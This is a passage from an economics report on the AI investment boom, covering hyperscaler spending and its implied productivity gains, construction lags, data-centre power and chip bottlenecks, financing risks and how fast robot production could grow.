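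2,452 = 155 + 620(B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620B

The solution is B = 2.7, which means that productivity in the AI sector must have risen by about 170% for the last dollar of spending to break even. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this one boom would add a total of about 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, far more than Acemoglu's 0.66% productivity gain over ten years. Their higher scenarios, which reach 58 points, assume a 50% chance of another equally large boom in each of two years. That probability represents maximum uncertainty and does not come from the investment data.

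The estimate of 2.7 is not very sensitive to how long the hardware lasts. The formula gives 2.3 for a six-year life and 3.0 for a three-year life. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026 spending, the formula would give 2.4.

The assumption that the companies are right matters much more. The calculation shows what managers would need to believe to justify their spending. They could be too optimistic, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They might also be racing for the same customers. When Wachter and Wachter apply the formula to each company separately, the implied boom ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. A general improvement in AI should not be three times as large for one company as for another, so some of the spending is probably an attempt to win market share.

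Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. Some of the spending in 2022 went to warehouses and offices, so the original stock of AI capital was smaller than $620 billion and has grown by a larger factor. Companies with market power may also hold back investment to keep prices high.

Wachter and Wachter leave adjustment costs out of the calculation until 2029, and from then on assume that firms close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. They rejected the usual quadratic costs because, under them, investment starts high and then slows after a single improvement in productivity, whereas actual spending has sped up every year since 2023. Delays in manufacturing and in getting power could explain this acceleration, and so could managers raising their expectations several times. If managers did so, the data do not measure a single boom that has already happened,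 and part of the 2.7 is a bet on future progress.

### Share prices and borrowing in autumn 2026

Share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 because investors worried about AI companies' prospects, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report*. The Bank still considered valuations too high on some measures after the fall, and heavily dependent on technology companies earning the profits that investors expect from AI.

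In Caballero's model, valuations fall after both successful and failed booms, so the sell-off cannot be used to determine which is under way. It also does not refute Wachter and Wachter's estimate, which concerns what managers believed when they made their plans. It suggests that investors have become less sure that those plans will be profitable, or now want a higher return for the risk. A cut in the companies' 2027 spending would be stronger evidence, because it would show that managers had changed their minds too.

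Borrowing makes a loss of confidence more dangerous. In the same report, the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues would more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all issues by investment-grade companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank also put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of it could spread.

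Leases and purchase commitments make investment partly irreversible before construction begins. Companies that have signed them may keep spending after their share prices fall, then cut back sharply when the contracts run out. Steady construction in the months after a sell-off would therefore be weak evidence of how much they will build later.

Higher borrowing costs would affect long-lived assets most. Under the payback condition above, raising the cost of capital from 10% to 13% increases the yearly revenue that three-year chips must earn, after running costs, by 7%. For a power plant that lasts 30 years, the increase is more than a fifth. Investors in power plants and factories also have more reason to wait than chip buyers, because they cannot correct a mistake within a few years. Higher borrowing costs could therefore delay the power plants and factories needed for AI-driven industrial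 change, even if companies kept buying chips.

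## How long plants take to build and how far building can be hurried

A company that has raised the money for a factory earns nothing from it until it opens. Economists have studied this delay, called time to build, since the nineteenth century, but Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, made it a standard part of business cycle models. They asked whether a growth model could reproduce fluctuations in the American economy after the Second World War. In their model, a plant took four quarters to build, and the firm paid an equal share of the cost in each. A firm that got good news in spring could not use a new plant until the following spring, so it had to predict demand a year ahead.

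The model fitted the quarterly data surprisingly well, though Geert Rouwenhorst argued in 1991 that the lag contributed little to the fit. But his argument concerned ordinary business cycles, in which output moves by a few percent. A lag matters much more when capital is growing by half each year.

Time to build differs from a convex adjustment cost, under which a firm can have new machines as soon as it likes if it pays enough, and each machine starts earning once it is in place. When a plant takes time to build, the firm commits money for months or years before the project produces anything. Suppose a company spends $100 million evenly over two years on a plant that will earn $20 million a year. At 10% interest, it has about $111 million tied up by opening day, including interest. It has also gone two years without the plant's output, which is usually the larger loss.

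### How long construction takes

Researchers start the clock at different points, which explains much of the difference between their results.

American nonresidential projects take about a year and a half from the start of construction to completion. Montgomery (1995), in *"Time-to-Build" Completion Patterns for Nonresidential Structures*, found an average of 17 months between 1961 and 1991. Factories have not become much quicker to build since then. The Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* puts the average for manufacturing projects of $10 million or more at 19.3 months for those finished in 2013–2014 and 17.9 months for those finished in 2021–2022. These are mostly modest plants, with an average value of $48.5 million in 2021–2022, so the averages are little evidence of how long the largest factories take.

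The wait is longer when measured from the day a company announces a project. *The Facts About Time-To-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) used newspaper and trade journal articles to follow new plants by companies listed in the United States. The lead time was about two years in most industries and did not change over the business cycle. Only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned their projects.

Fernandes and Rigato's *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (2025) covers a much larger sample of 42,691 completed projects in India, including steel plants, office buildings, irrigation canals and airport terminals. The median project took 2.5 years from announcement to completion. The mean was 3.5 years because some projects took far longer, with one in ten taking ten years or more. Manufacturing was among the quickest sectors and transport among the slowest.

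The true Indian lags are probably even longer, because Fernandes and Rigato could measure completion times only for finished projects. Of the more than 106,000 projects in their full database, some were still under construction when the data ended, and the data provider had lost track of almost a third.

Bigger projects also take longer in the Indian data. A project that costs 1% more takes 0.18% longer, so one that costs ten times as much takes about 50% longer. If size itself causes the delay, ten small plants built side by side would open in about two-thirds of the time needed for one plant costing as much as all ten. That would be a reason to prefer small standard plants when speed matters, even if large ones were somewhat cheaper to run. However, Koeva Brooks found little effect of size, so this advantage is uncertain.

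Before construction can start, a developer has to hire architects, finish the design and get official approval. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012), a Federal Reserve study, measured this planning period for 82,303 American offices, shops, hotels and warehouses between 1999 and 2010. The average was 17 months, or more than 28 months when projects were weighted by cost. Planning lags lengthened by three to four months over those years, and local regulation explained some of the variation between cities.

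Factories may need less planning than this. The only earlier estimate that Millar and colleagues found was Thomas Mayer's 1960 survey of industrial plants, which put planning at 7 months and construction at 15. But Mayer's figures are old, and Millar and colleagues probably underestimate planning time for large projects, because they count it only from when the developer hired an architect. For the few projects with earlier records, which were mostly large, developers had announced their intentions about eight months before that.

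Planning costs little compared with construction, and a company can design its next plant while builders finish the current one, so planning need not slow a steady expansion much. It delays growth most at the beginning, when AI makes new kinds of factory profitable and few companies have plans ready. If planning takes 17 months and construction takes 18, the first new plants would open almost three years after companies decide to build them.

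### What a lag does to compound growth

A construction lag slows compound growth because new plants cannot help build others until they open. The following calculation is a simplified illustration, not a published estimate.

Suppose capital would grow at a rate r if every plant opened the moment its owner paid for it. With a lag of τ (tau) years, the plants that open today are the ones companies ordered τ years ago, when they had less capital to build with:

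change in capital today = r × capital τ years ago

If capital grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller τ years ago by a factor of e^(gτ). Dividing both sides by today's capital and rearranging gives

g × e^(gτ) = r

Here companies pay for the whole plant at the start. If they spread the payments evenly over construction, less money sits idle, and the growth rate becomes g = ln(1 + rτ)/τ. The table uses r = 0.8. Without a lag, this gives a doubling time close to the one year Binder calculates for a fully automated economy.

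| Construction lag | Growth rate, paid at the start | Doubling time, paid at the start | Doubling time, paid evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.87 years | 0.87 years |
| 6 months | 59% | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 1 year | 49% | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |

A two-year lag makes the doubling time about twice as long if companies pay at the start, and about two-thirds longer if they spread the payments evenly. Growth remains extremely fast by historical standards in every row.

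The same lag hardly matters at ordinary growth rates. If r is 3%, a two-year lag only lengthens the doubling time from 23 years to a little over 24, because capital was almost as large two years ago as it is now. Normal growth therefore gives little idea of how much construction lags would slow an industrial explosion.

Construction lags also reduce the benefit of better technology. If improved robots doubled r from 0.8 to 1.6, the doubling time would halve without a lag. With a one-year lag and payment at the start, it would fall only from 1.4 years to 0.9. The faster the economy could otherwise grow, the more it gains from quicker construction.

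Rapid growth would also leave much capital unfinished. With a two-year lag and r = 0.8, projects under construction, counted at their full cost, would be worth about 1.1 times as much as all the capital in use, compared with about 6% as much at r = 0.03. A fast-growing economy would therefore be unusually vulnerable to a loss of funding, because more than half of what companies had paid for would not yet be earning anything.

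### Can firms choose how long construction takes?

The calculation treats the lag as fixed, but companies can build faster by hiring more workers or running night shifts. Comparing fast and slow projects makes it hard to tell how much this helps, because a badly run company may both choose difficult projects and build them slowly. Fernandes and Rigato needed an event that changed a company's incentive to hurry without directly affecting its construction sites.

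Fernandes and Rigato used an audit of Indian banks that began in 2015, when the country's central bank started checking whether commercial banks were hiding bad loans. Banks with many hidden losses had to set more money aside, which left them with less to lend. Companies that normally borrowed from those banks lost credit through no fault of their own. Fernandes and Rigato compared these companies' projects with those of companies whose banks had fewer problems, controlling for differences between companies and for events in each state and industry.

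The companies that lost more credit started fewer projects but finished existing ones sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the troubled banks reduced new projects by about 7.5%. It also raised the quarterly chance of finishing an ongoing project by about 6%, from roughly 4.0% to 4.2%.

Fernandes and Rigato argue that a company short of credit may pay to build faster because scarce credit makes money today more valuable than money later. The company hurries to complete a nearly finished plant, which will soon bring in cash, but may slow down one it has barely begun, which will need years of further spending. The data fit this explanation, since projects that were probably close to completion sped up the most, while new ones slowed down.

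Companies might instead have finished sooner by building less than planned. Fernandes and Rigato got similar results when they excluded the projects that were easiest to scale back.

The experiment is good evidence that companies have some control over construction time, but the effect is small and does not show that they could halve it. The experiment also suggests that companies could keep completing projects for a while after lenders lose confidence in an AI boom, even as they stop starting new ones.

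### What hurrying costs

Fernandes and Rigato built a model to put a price on speed. Each project requires a fixed total amount of spending, and the company can spend up to a natural rate n without penalty. If it spends at a faster rate i, it pays an additional cost of

κ(i − n)²/2

per quarter. The constant κ (kappa) measures how expensive it is to hurry. The extra cost covers overtime, rushed deliveries and crews getting in each other's way. The company speeds up until

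1 + κ(i − n) = value of one more dollar's worth of progress

This is the q rule from earlier, applied to a single project. If κ is very large, the company never hurries construction and the lag is fixed. The two frictions are similar enough that some of the adjustment costs economists infer from slow investment may really be construction lags, so adding both in full could count the same delay twice.

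Fernandes and Rigato's calibration gives a typical Indian project a natural construction time of about three years and a κ of 30.1, measured in quarters for a project of size 1. If the company builds at a constant speed, these values imply the following costs.

| Construction time | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 36 months | 0% |
| 27 months | 10% |
| 18 months | 62% |
| 12 months | 167% |
| 6 months | 520% |

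Cutting the first nine months from the schedule costs little, but the cost then rises quickly. How much a company should shorten the schedule depends on what the plant will earn. Ignoring interest but counting the profit from opening early, the cheapest schedule is about 30 months if the plant will earn 20% of its normal cost each year, and about 20 months if it will earn 100%. At 800% a year, close to the return on Binder's robot that pays for itself in six weeks, it is about eight months.

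Very profitable uses of AI could therefore shorten construction considerably. But the lower rows of the table go far beyond the evidence, since the Indian companies changed their speed only slightly. The calibration also leaves out the external costs that would arise if every company hurried at once.

Some projects could save money by going faster. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, studied 459 oil and gas projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010. They estimated that about 88% could have been faster and cheaper. On average, finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million.

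Earlier researchers had found the opposite. In the 1970s, Edwin Mansfield studied industrial innovations and David Teece studied technology transfers between countries, and both concluded that faster projects generally cost more. They relied largely on managers' estimates of what a different schedule would have cost. The managers were probably imagining well-run projects, in which the only way to save time is to spend more. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida studied how projects had actually gone. On a badly run project, workers wait for parts while the company keeps paying for offices and rented equipment, so delay raises costs.

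Both findings can be true. Shortening a schedule lowers cost at first by removing wasted time, then raises it once the company has to pay for overtime and crowded sites. Most of the oil and gas projects seem to have been built more slowly than the cheapest schedule. Still, 88% may be too high. Projects with difficult ground or unfamiliar technology tend to be both slow and expensive, and if the estimates do not fully account for this, they will make speed look cheaper than it is.

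A company may not be able to get rid of this waste just by deciding to. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that larger firms and those with more experienced managers made better use of time, as did firms in richer and more politically stable countries. Pacheco-De-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2008) estimated in *Speed and Tobin's Q*, an earlier study of the same industry, that a firm whose abilities let it build a month faster than the industry norm was worth $214.3 million more on average. If speed were easy to copy, competitors would probably have removed much of this advantage. AI that schedules work and spots problems early might spread good management, which would shorten construction without adding workers.

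### What money can and cannot speed up

The US government built the Pentagon in about 16 months during the Second World War. Workers were on site around the clock, and architects were still drawing some parts of the building while crews put up others. Fernandes and Rigato cite the increase from an original budget of $35 million to a final bill of $63 million as the cost of this haste, though some of it came from a larger design. The project shows that an owner can build faster by paying for more labour, and by overlapping planning and construction if they accept some expensive corrections.

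Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, similarly overlapped stages by paying companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The doses would have been worthless if a vaccine had failed, but making them early saved months when a vaccine worked. Volunteers still had to wait three or four weeks between their first and second doses, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after that.

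Factories have waits of this kind too. Concrete usually needs about four weeks to reach its design strength, although builders can use faster-setting mixes or precast sections. Engineers have to run new equipment for a while to find its faults. A company cannot pay to speed up a public hearing, though a government can change the rules. The manufacturer of a large turbine or a specialised machine tool may have already sold its next year's output. One buyer can pay for earlier delivery, but this makes the others wait longer.

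Suppose a factory needs four months for permits and then 14 months for construction. The company orders the machines on the first day, and they arrive 16 months later. Installation and testing take six months once the building and machines are both ready, so the project takes 24 months. Doubling the number of builders might cut construction to seven months, but the building would then stand empty until the machines arrived, and the project would still take 22 months. If the machines also came in eight months, the total would fall to 17 months. Robots that could build day and night would therefore save little time by themselves if deliveries, approvals and tests stayed as slow as before.

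Tesla's factory in Shanghai is often cited to show how fast a plant can be built. The company says it went from permits to a finished plant in 168 working days in 2019, but that count leaves out the preparation. Tesla signed its agreement with Shanghai in July 2018 and delivered the first cars about a year and a half later, at the end of 2019. That is still very fast for a car factory. The project had strong support from the city government, and installing a simplified version of a production line that Tesla already ran in California probably helped a lot.

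People remember these projects because they were exceptionally quick, so they are a poor guide to the average. The fastest 1% of completed projects in Fernandes and Rigato's sample would provide more than 400 success stories, even though the median project took two and a half years. Famous projects also tend to get first claim on workers, equipment and official attention. In 2020, the Chinese authorities built hospitals in Wuhan within weeks by bringing in workers and machinery from across the country, which they could not have done for every building site in China at once.

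Record construction times are a rough guide to what builders could achieve if the same conditions became common. In the early years of an AI-driven expansion, most companies would be building unfamiliar plants and competing for scarce equipment, so a construction lag of one to two years is a reasonable assumption, plus planning time for the first plants. A lag of about six months could become normal later if companies repeated standard designs on prepared sites and their suppliers had grown enough to deliver on time.

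## What the data-centre build-out shows about physical limits

The AI data-centre boom is a test of how fast capital can grow when companies expect very high returns. The buyers are among the world's richest companies, and they are in a hurry.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on new capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. With Oracle, the total is about $755 billion on Wachter and Wachter's figures, five times the 2023 level. That is growth of about 70% a year, the same rate that Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gives for the period up to 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies to spend over $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first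 time exceed what their operations bring in. The totals differ partly because only some include leased equipment.

With Wachter and Wachter's starting capital stock of $620 billion and depreciation of 25% a year, the five companies' spending gives investment rates of roughly 36% of their capital stock in 2024, 55% in 2025 and 84% in 2026. At the 2026 rate, their capital stock would grow by 59% in a year and double in about 18 months.

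These rates are far higher than those behind most estimates of adjustment costs. The calculation overstates real growth somewhat, because part of the spending reflects higher prices and part has gone into unfinished sites. It is also of little use for judging how costly the haste was. At an investment rate of 84%, the last dollar of capital must be worth $1.84 once installed if *a* is one year and $3.52 if *a* is three, and companies this optimistic about AI might accept either.

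Computing power has grown faster than spending, which is possible because newer chips do more per dollar. By late 2025, customers worldwide had received chips equivalent to about 15 million of Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *Largest AI Data Center* reports a trend in which the capacity of the largest single site doubles every seven months, or more than triples each year. That trend includes sites due to open as late as 2028, so some of the growth has yet to happen. The largest site can also grow faster than total computing power if companies concentrate their chips in fewer places.

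### From a decision to a working site

A 200-megawatt campus uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes and costs roughly $8.2 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes $5.6 billion of this to computers, $2.2 billion to the building and $0.4 billion to extra power infrastructure. The power infrastructure is only 5% of the cost, but it often determines when the site can open.

The developer first needs land and permits. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of data-centre timelines, leaves out most of this stage because developers rarely publish the dates. The stage can be very short where officials want the project. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, got its initial permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying.

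The next limit is electricity. In most of the United States, a new power plant typically waits five to seven years for a grid connection. In Texas the wait is two to three years, because the state lets plants connect before all the transmission upgrades are finished and cuts their output when lines are overloaded. The wait for a data centre may be different. In Britain, Phillips-Robins and colleagues put it at roughly three years in Scotland and five or more in some other places.

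A site on the grid also needs transformers to convert high-voltage electricity to a voltage its equipment can use. Their lead time is 18 to 24 months, according to gentic.news, a less reliable source than the others.

A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating power on site, but the wait for a large gas turbine can be about as long. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, as Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. A new customer could therefore wait about five years. Power from either source can take longer to get than anything else the site needs. Developers can often get fuel cells or solar panels with batteries sooner, but fuel cells cost more and solar needs a lot of land.

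Builders put up the shell while the developer arranges the power. At Abilene, OpenAI had power for the first 147 megawatts after 13 months, and Epoch AI estimates that this phase was operating about 16 months after construction began. When it tracks large sites by satellite, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. If Abilene followed that pattern, its first buildings had finished roofs about 11 months after construction began.

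Developers usually receive the chips near the end of a project but have to order them much earlier. According to Ambition Capital's investment newsletter *The Race for the Warm Shell*, Nvidia reserves its most advanced chips for customers who commit 12 to 18 months ahead. If a company orders on time but then has to wait for power, its chips can end up ageing in a warehouse.

Because these steps overlap, a typical American project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. They assume a favourable state such as Texas and average across sites that use the grid and sites that generate their own power. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. Construction times for the largest sites range from just over one year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). So even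 very rich buyers usually need two years, the top of the range suggested for factories in the previous section.

### The fastest site and the late ones

Elon Musk's company xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, far faster than any other large site has been built.

| Site | Size | Time to first operation |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | over 100,000 H100 chips | 4 months |
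| Stargate, Abilene | 147 MW | 13–16 months |
| Amazon and Anthropic, Indiana | nearly 500 MW | within 18 months |
| Typical American project | 100 MW | 24 months from approval |
| Typical German project | 100 MW | 42 months from approval |
| Colt, Mumbai | 100 MW | 6 years from buying the land |

xAI saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory, so it did not have to put up a building. It also brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Occam Edge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* says that xAI put speed ahead of permits and now faces a lawsuit under the Clean Air Act for operating without them. Some of the cost of its speed therefore fell on neighbours, who had to breathe the exhaust.

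Occam Edge says xAI installed 300 megawatts in those four months, which is probably too high. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them would use about 140 megawatts. The 300-megawatt figure fits the site after xAI expanded it in a second phase, whose hardware alone cost nearly $10 billion.

Other companies could not all copy this, because empty factories of that size and spare mobile turbines are scarce. xAI's next site, Colossus 2, was slower, though much larger. In May, Quartz (2026) reported a projection that it would take 12 months to reach one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

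Delays are expensive for these companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million, about 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. The loss is much smaller than a year's revenue, which would be over $2 billion, because most of that revenue is postponed, not lost, and the company can often put off paying for its chips. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* cites an industry figure of $14.2 million a month for a 60-megawatt site, which is about half as much per megawatt.

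Even so, many projects are late. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, totalling over 30 gigawatts, but SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027* now forecasts only about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts. In October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A count published that month in the *Financial Times* found that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed or withdrawn, or had failed to win approval, during the year. iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site, summarised the story and added that power and permit problems were holding up some Stargate sites.

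The shortfall in SynMax's figures exaggerates the physical obstacles, because many of the announced projects were never likely to happen. Developers often ask for grid connections in several places and build in only one. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers withdraw two-thirds of data-centre power requests when they have to pay for them. Announcements are a poor guide to how much companies will build, so forecasters should rely instead on sites where construction has started.

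### The chain behind the chips

A data centre also depends on factories planned years earlier. A fabrication plant, or fab, makes AI chips by printing circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, the most advanced of which come only from the Dutch company ASML. In the last stage, called advanced packaging, another plant joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

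In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long it takes to expand this chain:

- ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. With installation and the months needed to get most chips to work, a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years.
- A new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years. Construction accounts for about three of these at the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and permits and other preparation account for much of the rest.

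A company that decided in late 2026 to build a new fab would therefore get its first chips in 2030 or 2031. Until then, the industry has to get more from existing plants, by adding machines or by switching production lines from phone and laptop chips to AI chips.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, as the bottlenecks in 2025. The scarcest component limits the number of finished chips, so doubling the output of processors would have yielded few extra without more memory.

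Epoch AI predicted from these lead times that the growth of computing power would slow, with each tenfold increase in an AI company's computing power adding about a year to the wait. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Spending has shown no sign of such a slowdown so far. However, the prediction was about individual AI companies, which have been able to outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue once they use most of what the industry makes. Their growth would then depend on total chip production, and speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes because AI capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year.

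### Which shortages money relieved

High prices have helped most where buyers could use a substitute. Developers of about 30% of planned American data centres now expect to generate some power on site, according to an analysis that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. On-site power is often more expensive than grid power, but electricity costs AI data centres less than a tenth of their revenue, so their operators can afford it. Charging developers for their place in the grid queue also helps, because it removes requests that were never serious.

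Higher spending has done much less to relieve the shortage of large turbines. In the Carnegie estimates, paying double for turbines costs a site $168 million, slightly less than a three-month delay. A developer should therefore be willing to pay twice the normal price to open three months sooner. But if every developer does this, it only raises prices until manufacturers have expanded their factories, which they may hesitate to do if they doubt the boom will last.

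Memory is a similar case. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy: Current Evidence* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff study mostly completed in June, found that prices had risen for direct inputs to data centres such as memory chips. Manufacturers can make more high-bandwidth memory by making less of the ordinary kind, which helps AI companies but hurts people buying phones and computers.

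Changing the rules could release more power than a higher price would. Grid operators build for the few hours of highest demand, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those sites could reduce their grid demand 1% of the time. American AI data centres will need only 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Sites would need batteries, or software that moves work elsewhere for a few hours, but installing these takes far less time than building a power station.

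### Local opposition

Some of the limits are political. A Gallup survey in March 2026 found that 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Pew found that the share who considered data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) collects both results. People also worry about their electricity bills and about losing their jobs to AI.

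In November 2026, voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. These votes cover a small part of the country, and developers can still build where they are welcome. But a good site needs land, power and permission in the same place, so each restriction raises the value of the remaining sites and the competition for them. Developers might win over some towns by paying for grid upgrades or local services. But if people mainly oppose AI itself, payments are less likely to work, and new robot factories and the power stations that supply them could meet the same resistance.

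### One industry's boom and a whole economy's

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that the data-centre boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to American production. The total effect rises to about 0.6% when it includes the rise in share prices, which encouraged people to spend more.

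The official accounts for that quarter are consistent with a small effect on growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Furman's estimate comes from a single model and leaves out productivity gains from using AI. It is also a poor measure of how fast companies are building, because imported servers are as useful to their owners as domestic ones.

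The imports show how much the boom has relied on the rest of the world. It may also have relied on other American industries building less. Spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% over the past year after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell by 22%. Private investment outside the AI build-out has dropped from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The boom probably caused only part of these declines. Factory construction had been unusually high because of government subsidies for chip and battery plants, so some decline was likely anyway. But AI companies compete with other builders for electricians and equipment, and Furman notes that their extra demand also pushes up interest rates, and that they can afford higher rates more easily than a firm building warehouses can.

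An economy-wide expansion could not draw on other industries in this way. The AI build-out takes only about 2.5% of American GDP. Even the much larger one that Van Nieuwerburgh projects, which would exceed the railway and highway booms relative to the economy, would average about 3.6% a year up to 2032. The United States would have to invest about $60 trillion, nearly twice its annual output, to enlarge its entire capital stock by 59% in one year, as the five companies are roughly doing with theirs. If every country tried to expand at once, none could import most of its equipment without leaving another short. The external adjustment costs described earlier, such as higher machine prices and longer queues, would therefore be much larger than they have been for data centres.

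In an AI-driven industrial expansion, robots able to install wiring or assemble turbines would relieve the shortage of skilled workers that today's builders face, and manufacturers confident of lasting demand would have more reason to enlarge their factories. Until there are enough such robots, though, it is better to treat the 59% growth of the AI companies' capital as an upper limit for the whole economy than as a forecast.

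## How fast robot production could grow

Robots that could do most manual work would relieve the labour shortages that slow construction today, but only if there were millions of them. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, expects manufacturers to ship just over 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025.

Other counts differ a lot. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted 22,000 humanoids and IDC nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). A Chinese industry committee put shipments from China alone at over 40,000, as Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The committee may define a humanoid more broadly. By Counterpoint's count, growth continued in the third quarter, when manufacturers shipped over 16,000, according to the Russian news site Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных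 роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

Few of these robots replace workers. Over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing, and 5% went to warehouses and logistics.

Humanoid prices vary widely. Binder prices Unitree's child-sized G1 at about $13,500 and gives a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's larger Optimus. Morgan Stanley puts the cost of a humanoid at roughly $200,000, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). That seems high for the best-selling robots. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, had revenue of almost $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, so it earned at most $31,000 per robot.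 But no robot on sale can do most manual work, and one that could might need better hands and cost more.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. In their scenario, demand is nearly unlimited and manufacturers can raise as much money as they need. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, so human engineers, managers and workers still run the expansion.

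They start with the growth of five kinds of robot:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If these trends continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in the world by 2031. Denain and Rivière do not trust that figure, because doubling output is much easier from a few hundred robots than from a few hundred thousand, and because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. They consider the trend for quadrupeds more reliable, since customers already use these robots for inspection and security.

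The estimate of how much a surge in demand would speed up production comes from comparing how fast production grew before and after earlier shocks. A figure of 2 in the middle columns means output doubled each year.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
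| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, excluding rubber and drones. Multiplying current growth by these ratios gives doubling times of 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. The second range is slightly too narrow, because the same multiplication gives about 10–20 months for arms alone.

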